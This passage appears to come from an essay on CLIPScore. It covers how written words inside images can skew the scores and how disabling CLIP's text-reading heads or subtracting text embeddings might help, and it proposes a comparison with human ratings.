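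Subtraction could backfire when the written word names the object in the picture. The embedding of "text reading 'pizza'" presumably resembles the embedding of "pizza", so subtracting it from the image embedding of a pizza labeled "pizza" might remove some of the evidence for the actual pizza. A good picture would then score lower because it has a label.

All three methods would do worse on prompts that ask for writing, and could do worse when writing is the best way to identify something, like a brand of cereal or a street in Paris. The human-made scientific figures lost about half their score under ROT13, so a scorer that ignored writing would miss much of what makes a good diagram match its caption. For prompts like these, text-recognition software could check the wording separately.

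Nobody seems to have tested whether CLIPScore matches people's ratings of generated images better with its reading heads switched off. The studies of those heads measured classification, and the ROT13 experiment changed the figures, not the encoder. A proper test would score the same images with the normal and the altered encoder and compare both rankings with people's, separately for prompts that do and don't ask for text. The altered encoder's rankings should be closer to people's on prompts that don't ask for text, but only if the generators put words from the prompt in their images. If they rarely do, switching off the heads would change very little, and CLIPScore would still have trouble with colours and counting.
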